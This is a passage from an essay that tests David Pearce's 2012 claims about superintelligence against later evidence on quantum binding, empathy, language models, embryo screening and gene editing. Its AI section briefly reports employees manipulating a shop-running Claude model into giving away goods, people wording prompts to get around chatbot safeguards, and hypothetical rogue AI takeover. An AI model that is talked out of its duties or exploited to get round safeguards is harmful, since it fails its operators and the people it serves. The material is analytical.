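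The reply is consistent with Tegmark's arithmetic, but Pearce would have to explain how a shared quantum state that lasts only 10⁻¹⁹ seconds could form at all. Neurons can come to share a quantum state only by interacting, directly or through something that passes between them, and nothing passes between them faster than light. In 10⁻¹⁹ seconds light travels 0.03 nanometres, less than the width of an atom. It needs about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds to cross a centimetre of brain, hundreds of millions of times longer than the shared state is supposed to last.

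The other problem is that it is unclear what the frames do. A neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire, long enough for some 10¹⁶ frames. If ordinary nerve impulses select the frames, the impulses seem to determine behavior, and a classical machine that reproduced them would behave just as the brain does, though it might still lack consciousness. But Pearce also says that binding gives animals an enormous practical advantage over classical computers, and it is hard to see where that advantage would come from if a classical machine could behave the same way.

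### The proposed test

Pearce (2014) proposed an experiment to settle the matter and presented it at a consciousness conference in Tucson two years later. The experimenter grows a network of living neurons in a dish and trains it to recognise several different inputs. The experimenter then uses ordinary recording to identify which neurons fire together for each input, and finally looks for quantum interference with a device developed from the matter-wave interferometer. A matter-wave interferometer sends particles through a series of gratings to check whether they spread and overlap like waves.

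The conjecture fails if there is no interference, or if there is interference but the superpositions are noise unrelated to what the network is recognising. Pearce predicts a perfect match, in which the superposed neurons are exactly the ones that fire together. Finding interference alone would not support the conjecture much, since standard quantum mechanics already implies that fleeting superpositions occur everywhere.

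Nobody appears to have run the test, and Pearce places it beyond present technology. In a Vienna experiment reported in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025) showed interference in sodium clusters of more than 7,000 atoms, about 8 nanometres across. The experiment beat the previous record tenfold on the standard measure of how severely an experiment tests quantum mechanics at large scales. But a neuron is billions of times heavier than one of these clusters. The clusters also flew through an ultra-high vacuum, whereas a neuron has to stay warm and wet to work. The Vienna physicists measured where whole particles went, while Pearce wants to detect a pattern of firing in cells that stay put, and it isn't clear what would replace the beam and gratings used in Vienna.

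Recent experiments on quantum effects in biology have mostly followed Penrose and Hameroff. In 2024 a group at Wellesley College gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that they took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that microtubules play some part in anaesthesia, but their role could be entirely classical. The same year, another team reported that microtubules in solution re-emit a larger share of the ultraviolet light they absorb than their separate building blocks do, and attributed this to a collective quantum effect. The team did not study working neurons. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience*, also from 2024, is closer to Pearce's view. It proposes that experience arises whenever a superposition forms and that entanglement, the sharing of one quantum state between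 several parts, solves the binding problem. It sets out a programme of experiments but reports no results that bear on binding.

### Accounts that do without quantum coherence

Most neuroscientists look for an explanation in ordinary nerve activity. One old idea is that neurons responding to the same object fire in step, which marks their signals as belonging together. Treisman argued that attention picks out a location and combines the features the brain has registered there. Her theory fits the case of the man who swapped colours, since the parietal lobes help to direct attention in space.

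Two theories address consciousness more generally. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for memory, speech and planning all to use it. According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Supporters of integrated information theory usually agree with Pearce that ordinary digital computers are not conscious, but their reason is how the circuits are wired. Pearce's claim about computers could therefore be right even if his quantum conjecture is wrong.

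Supporters of both theories worked with neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium, which published its results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). They agreed in advance what would count against each theory, then showed pictures to 256 people while recording their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or electrodes inside the skull. Workspace theorists had predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, when a picture disappeared. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026), there was no such burst, although the same sites had responded strongly when the picture appeared. Integrated information theorists had predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised while the picture was in view, but the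 researchers did not find that either.

The consortium declined to declare a winner, and workspace theorists have published their own interpretation of the data. Pearce could fairly say that nobody has a confirmed classical account of unity. But the missing synchrony is also awkward for him, because he assumes in his own test that the neurons representing an object fire together. The recordings could not have detected states lasting 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, so they neither support nor refute the quantum part of his theory. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues plan further tests of the same two theories in monkeys and mice (*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, 2026).

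### Feeling what others feel

Pearce's hopes for a kinder species depend partly on mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people feel touch themselves when they see someone else being touched. He writes that it makes deliberate unfriendliness "in effect, biologically impossible". Researchers can test this claim by studying people who have the condition.

About 1.6% of people have mirror-touch, according to *Why vicarious experience is not an instance of synesthesia*. That figure comes from a study of 567 students that did not rely on self-reports. The researchers tapped volunteers on the face while showing them someone else being touched, and looked for people who confused the touch they saw with the one they felt. Feeling pain at the sight of another's pain seems to be far more common, at around 30%. Culture may make a difference. Li, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Vicarious experiences of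 touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample*, found more reports of mirror-touch among 298 Chinese participants than in comparable Western groups.

In 2007 Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward gave an empathy questionnaire to ten mirror-touch synaesthetes and twenty other people. The synaesthetes scored higher on emotional reactions to others, but not on working out what others think or on social skills. In *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* (2016), Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues studied the largest group tested by then and did not find the superior empathy that earlier researchers had reported.

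The best evidence for Pearce's view is behavioural. In 2019 Kalliopi Ioumpa and colleagues asked 18 women with mirror-touch or mirror-pain synaesthesia, and a similar number without it, to divide money between themselves and another player. The synaesthetes gave more away. They also described distressing pictures as more upsetting, though their bodies reacted no more strongly. These results deserve weight, but sharing a little more money in a game is much less than being unable to hurt anyone.

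Researchers also disagree about what causes mirror-touch synaesthesia. *Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a 2024 review, describes two explanations, which could both be true. One is that the brain areas for touch are overactive. Banissy and Ward (2013) explain in *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia* that in most people these areas respond to the sight of touch without producing any sensation, so a stronger response might produce one. The other is that synaesthetes distinguish less sharply between themselves and other people. Pearce takes mirror-touch to be a more accurate grasp of someone else's point of view. But if the second explanation is right, synaesthetes are partly mistaking another person's experience for their own, which makes them a poor model for a mind that is supposed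 to understand every perspective correctly.

### Autism and understanding minds

Baron-Cohen and colleagues also found that mirror-touch can occur in autistic people. This finding is hard to fit into Pearce's scheme, which puts mirror-touch close to perfect empathy and autism at the opposite extreme. Pearce writes that autistic people fail to understand other minds and that autistic intelligence "cannot begin to understand its own mind". He then likens this to classical computers' inability to understand people.

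The claim goes back to an experiment that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. Children watched a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave, after which another doll moved it to a box. When asked where Sally would look for the marble, 16 of 20 autistic children pointed to the box, while most of the other children correctly chose the basket. The other four autistic children answered correctly, so even the founding study did not show a universal inability. Francesca Happé later pooled results from 70 autistic children and found that many did pass, but late. They had an even chance of passing once their language reached the level of a typical nine-year-old, compared with about a four-year-old's level for other children. In 2019 Morton Ann Gernsbacher and Melanie Yergeau reviewed the wider literature and argued that many of the original findings had failed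 to replicate, and that results on different tests of understanding minds often do not agree.

Autistic people more often have trouble identifying and describing their own emotions than other people do, a difficulty called alexithymia. In a 2019 review of 15 studies, about half of autistic people had it, compared with 5% of non-autistic people.

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, because non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic people. To test this, Catherine Crompton and her colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along chains of eight in 2020. Chains of autistic people preserved as much detail as chains of non-autistic people, but mixed chains lost more. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 311 people in 2025, the mixed chains did as well as the others. The larger study weakens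 Milton's explanation, but it doesn't support Pearce either, since the autistic participants again passed on the story as well as anyone else.

Pearce's comparison with computers would fail even if he were right about autism. By his own account, autistic people have the unified experience that computers lack. If they still could not understand minds, then unified experience would not be enough for understanding minds, and a computer's failure to understand people would not be evidence that it lacked experience.

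## What AI and gene editing have done since 2012

When Pearce wrote the chapter, IBM's Watson, then the most famous AI, had just won the quiz show Jeopardy!. His predictions about machines were specific enough to check, and some have proved much more accurate than others.

### Mathematics and self-improvement

Pearce was right that formal intelligence, the sixth of his criteria, would grow with computing power. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing. Its research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day. The Quantum Insider explained in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026) that a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than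 a classical computer needs.

The proof may also bear on the fourth criterion, the ability to tell the important from the trivial. Pearce illustrated this ability by contrasting people who can name the weekday of any date with Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture. A machine that settles a well-known conjecture seems closer to Perelman, although two people, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, had chosen the question.

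Pearce's view of machines that improve machines has held up less well. He called talk of artificial intelligence exploding "just an anthropomorphic projection on our part", because a program is only a collection of algorithms and has no self to understand or improve. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in October its agents completed, unaided, about 46% of their assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. An agent can do this work without a self if it is skilled at running experiments and writing code.

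This isn't yet an explosion. People still assign the tasks, and the agents are uneven. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Two measurements seven months apart also can't show that each gain is bringing the next one sooner. But Pearce's objection that there was nothing there to improve itself has failed.

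### Outwitting people

Pearce expected people to outwit a hostile machine because it would misread them. A rogue classical AI, he wrote, would be vulnerable to "the low cunning of Machiavellian apes". He thought that a machine without experience would have to predict people from the physics of their brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe. He allowed that statistics could predict routine behaviour, such as Fred walking to the bus stop again today, but he didn't expect this to help a machine much. He also noted that people who hear a prediction about themselves can then make it false. That's true, but a human schemer faces the same problem to the same degree.

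Statistical prediction by language models now goes far beyond the example of Fred's bus stop. Developers train these models to continue enormous quantities of text in which people explain, hide and misjudge their motives. To do this well, a model seems to need some working account of what people believe and want.

Pearce's example of social intelligence was a chain such as "he believes that she hopes that they fear". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street et al., 2024) tested such chains with questions about short stories. GPT-4 did about as well as adults overall, and better on six-level chains. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or beat the people at spotting false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse at recognising a faux pas, apparently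 because it avoided committing to an answer without more evidence.

Models might pass such tests by imitating published examples. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman found signs of this in an earlier model. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that a person looking at it would expect chocolate.

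Experiments on real people are harder to explain this way. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations, which shows that it is not socially helpless.

A system can be good at persuasion and still be easy to fool, though, and some evidence supports Pearce on this point. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small office shop for about a month. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. That model is now several generations old, but people still find wording that gets around chatbots' safeguards. Because low cunning works only some of the time, it is a much weaker protection than Pearce described.

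### Driving and housework

Pearce predicted that an exponentially growing number of possibilities would defeat "any classical computational device in open-field contexts", that is, in places nobody has simplified in advance. He was criticizing brute force, in which a program searches through the possibilities. Most robots today instead learn from examples which possibilities are worth considering.

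Driving is the clearest test. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's taxis drove with nobody at the wheel (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*). The taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Waymo makes the problem easier by mapping its service areas beforehand and having staff who can send guidance when a car can't interpret a situation. But the cars still handle the unexpected things people do in city traffic, in real time and on classical chips.

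Pearce's scepticism has held up better for household robots, and his advice to remain agnostic about them was sound. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described a robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered, but it was slow and often made mistakes. A bumblebee also still does far more with a brain the size of a sesame seed than any robot does with a similar weight of electronics.

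### Software and its own ignorance

Pearce called it a "strong prediction" of his theory that classical computers would never support "software smart enough to understand their ignorance". If he meant ignorance in general, the prediction had failed by 2022. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they knew the answer. The estimates were fairly accurate on familiar kinds of question but less accurate on new ones.

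Pearce more likely meant that a computer could not understand that it lacks experience. This claim is much harder to test, because a model can learn from human writing to produce either "I am not conscious" or "I am conscious". An experimenter needs a way to check a model's statements about itself against what is going on inside it.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found a limited and unreliable form of self-monitoring. He recorded the pattern of internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's processing during an unrelated conversation, and tested whether the model could detect an injected thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It sometimes did so before the concept had affected anything it wrote, so it could not have inferred the concept from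 its own output. This kind of self-monitoring could exist without any experience.

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) found that models often described having experiences when told to attend to their own processing. Suppressing internal features associated with deception made one model claim experience more often, and strengthening them made it do so less. This counts against the idea that the model was simply role-playing, but the same features may affect many kinds of statement, and the model had learned from human descriptions of experience.

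Another approach examines how systems work and disregards the text they produce. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew 14 indicators of consciousness from scientific theories, such as whether a system broadcasts information widely among its parts. They found that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their working assumption was that the right computation is enough for consciousness. Pearce rejects that assumption, so meeting all 14 indicators would not convince him that a machine was conscious.

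Pearce has proposed tests of his own. In posts collected on HedWeb (2026), he predicts that if surgeons replaced the cells in V4, a brain region needed for seeing colour, with silicon substitutes, the patient would never see colour again and would complain about it. But if the substitutes sent the same signals as the original cells, the patient's mouth would receive the same signals as before, and the patient would report seeing colour. Pearce must therefore be predicting that silicon cannot reproduce the cells' signals, a claim about what the cells do that engineers could prove wrong.

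Simulating a worm's brain might settle the matter sooner. When asked whether a really good classical simulation of one would behave differently from the real brain, Pearce said he thought it would, because the simulation would lack binding. Zhao and colleagues (2024) have built a partial model of the roundworm *C. elegans*, with 136 of its 302 neurons, that zigzags towards food much as the animal does (*An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions*). They tuned the model to match the worm, so it isn't yet a fair test, but a complete simulation could be.

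### Social skill without consciousness

In 2012, Pearce believed that digital computers are zombies, meaning that they have no conscious experience, and that this makes them bad at dealing with people. It is now difficult to believe both. Language models can follow six nested states of mind and talk strangers into giving money away, so either these skills do not require consciousness or some digital computers are conscious.

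Pearce accepts the first option. He writes on HedWeb, "Zombie AI now outperforms humans in most cognitive domains", and says he has become "very cautious" about setting limits to what it can do. He compares this to chess, where a person with normal binding will beat someone who can see only one object at a time, but the program Stockfish, which has no binding, beats everyone.

Pearce's best reply, which he could also give to Yudkowsky, is that predicting behaviour is not the same as knowing what an experience is like. The persuasion and theory-of-mind results don't contradict this. Pearce adds that models can talk about consciousness because they learned from what conscious people wrote about it, which is a reasonable explanation of where the skill came from.

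However, the reply undermines two of Pearce's arguments. A machine can exploit fear without knowing how it feels, so he loses his reason for expecting people to outmanoeuvre a rogue AI. His other argument rests on binding disorders. People who lose some binding become less capable, which shows how human brains do certain jobs, but not that a machine built differently has to do them the same way.

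Pearce has also conceded more about understanding than the reply requires. The printed chapter describes computers as "invincibly ignorant" of problems about consciousness. In 2026 he writes that AIs can explain the binding problem more clearly than almost any human. He says Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom do not get it, but Claude "groks it". If so, a zombie can grasp a problem that some people with unified minds do not. The only knowledge Pearce can still say AIs lack is first-hand acquaintance, such as what someone learns by taking a psychedelic drug and cannot learn by reading about it.

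### Choosing embryos

Parents can already pay for embryo screening, the first step that Pearce described. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, and a company reads their DNA and gives each a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the embryo with the highest score would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average (*Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*). They also studied large families with grown children and found that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them.

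Scores have improved since then. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that a company called Heliospect was offering couples a gain of more than six IQ points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos (*US startup charging couples to 'screen embryos for IQ'*). A rough formula shows what that promise requires:

gain ≈ E × 15 × √(r²/2)

Here *r*² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts across the population, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. *E* is how far the best of a group usually stands above the group's average, in standard deviations, and is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The formula divides by two because genetic variation among siblings is only about half that of the population. A gain of six points from ten embryos would need a score that predicts about 13.5% of the variation. Testing 100 embryos with the same score would raise the gain only to about ten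 points, and few couples could produce that many embryos.

Editing embryos could in principle go further than choosing among them. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018 and went to prison for it. He had tried to protect twin girls from HIV by disabling a gene called CCR5, but the edits did not match the natural mutation he was trying to copy. On June 5, 2026, *Nature* reported that researchers had used base editing on human embryos. This method changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The report, which HedWeb quotes, called the technique "far from ready for the clinic", but companies hoping to make edited babies have attracted investors.

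### Editing adults

Pearce's explosion depends on people editing their own genes, and doctors have made progress with edits designed for one person, though to treat disease. Musunuru, Ahrens-Nicklas and colleagues (2025) treated a baby whose liver could not clear ammonia from his blood. They designed a base editor for his mutation, had it ready in about six months, and gave him three doses (*Patient-Specific In Vivo Gene Editing to Treat a Rare Genetic Disease*). He could then eat more protein and needed half as much of one medicine. A large team of specialists did this to correct one letter of DNA in one organ. The liver is also unusually easy to reach, because the fatty particles that carry the editor collect there.

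The brain is much harder to treat. In November 2024 US regulators approved the first gene therapy delivered directly into the brain, for children who cannot make enough dopamine. A surgeon drills through the skull and infuses a virus carrying a working copy of the missing gene. Pearce's biohacker, who wants extra NR2B and perhaps hundreds of later changes throughout the brain, would need a far less invasive method that could be repeated.

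Pearce predicted that the cost of reading one's genome and of home gene-manipulation kits would be trivial by "the end of the next decade." If he meant the 2020s, he is already right about the prices, with three years left in the decade. Consumer DNA tests are cheap, and The Odin sells, for less than $200, a kit for editing bacteria. But he introduced the kits in a passage about giving oneself an extra copy of a brain gene, and no kit does anything like that.

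In 2017 The Odin's founder, Josiah Zayner, tried something simpler, injecting his arm with DNA meant to disable a gene that limits muscle growth. He saw no obvious effect. The following year he told Sarah Zhang of The Atlantic that he regretted the stunt and worried that somebody would get hurt (*A Biohacker Regrets Publicly Injecting Himself With CRISPR*). California has since required sellers of gene-therapy kits to warn customers not to use them on themselves. Zayner's experience supports part of Nourbakhsh's criticism, since it is hard for a lone experimenter to tell whether an edit had any effect.

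The two routes differ most in speed. An embryo that parents choose in 2026 will not be doing genetics research until the late 2040s. An adult could start sooner, but the baby's doctors took six months just to design and manufacture one edit. An adult who edited a gene for learning would then have to wait for the brain to change and test whether the change helped. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks in seven months. Twenty years contain 34 such periods, so software could go through dozens of rounds of improvement while one selected embryo grew up.

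AI may shorten the biological cycle by designing better gene edits, as Pearce always hoped, but it cannot make a child grow up faster. He now sees a similar limit in medicine, writing on HedWeb that he doubts even a superintelligence could test treatments for ageing without controlled trials, which he expects to be extremely slow.

### What Pearce says now

In the 2020 essay, Pearce still made the strongest version of his case. He wrote that sentience is "literally inconceivable to a digital zombie" and doubted that anything so ignorant could have general intelligence. He also told a parable in which humans discover that they are software and try to take over their simulators' world. He thought this might well be impossible, and that an AI trying to seize our world would face similar obstacles. But unlike the humans in the parable, who are sealed in a simulation, today's AI systems read the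 same internet we do, send messages and operate machines.

Pearce's later slides, which mention a Google prize from 2024, describe full-spectrum superintelligence as a combination of zombie superintelligence, brain chips and genetically rewritten minds. The printed chapter already included all three, but he now expected machines to overtake ordinary humans soon in learning and memory as well as speed.

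In HedWeb's *Social Media Unsorted Postings* (2025), Pearce doubted that AI threatened life on Earth, because it had no understanding of experience. He also suggested that engineers could build machines that have no feelings but reliably detect sentient creatures and treat them kindly. That suggestion is in tension with the chapter, where benevolence comes from understanding what others feel.

By 2026 Pearce admitted that modern language models had left him "completely blindsided". He had expected the abolition of suffering to take centuries, but now wonders whether AI could achieve it in this century. He still expects politics to get in the way, and he still fears people more than machines. He joked that his estimate of the chance of doom had "somewhat increased" after an automated system at Meta deleted his Facebook account and 14 years of comments, with no human to appeal to.

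Pearce still thinks digital AI is not conscious, and he expects only biological minds to explore the many states of consciousness he thinks are possible. But he says he could be wrong, and that if AIs can suffer, ignoring their suffering would be a moral catastrophe.

More recently, after reading that human brain cells in a dish had played the video game *Doom*, Pearce suggested that a sentient module could be added to a nonconscious "zombie" AI. The AI could not feel what the module felt, but the module could in principle do anything a sentient mind can, including exploring new kinds of experience. This idea weakens the case for enhanced humans even if Pearce is right that digital AI is not conscious, because an AI with such a module might not need genetically rewritten humans to do the exploring.

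The AI-written "2026 edition" of the chapter is not a reliable guide to Pearce's current views. According to the log on HedWeb (2026), Claude added material on CRISPR, embryo screening and brain implants, and a section on whether language models are conscious. It kept the six criteria, the argument that superintelligence must be benevolent, and the claim that digital computers are not conscious.
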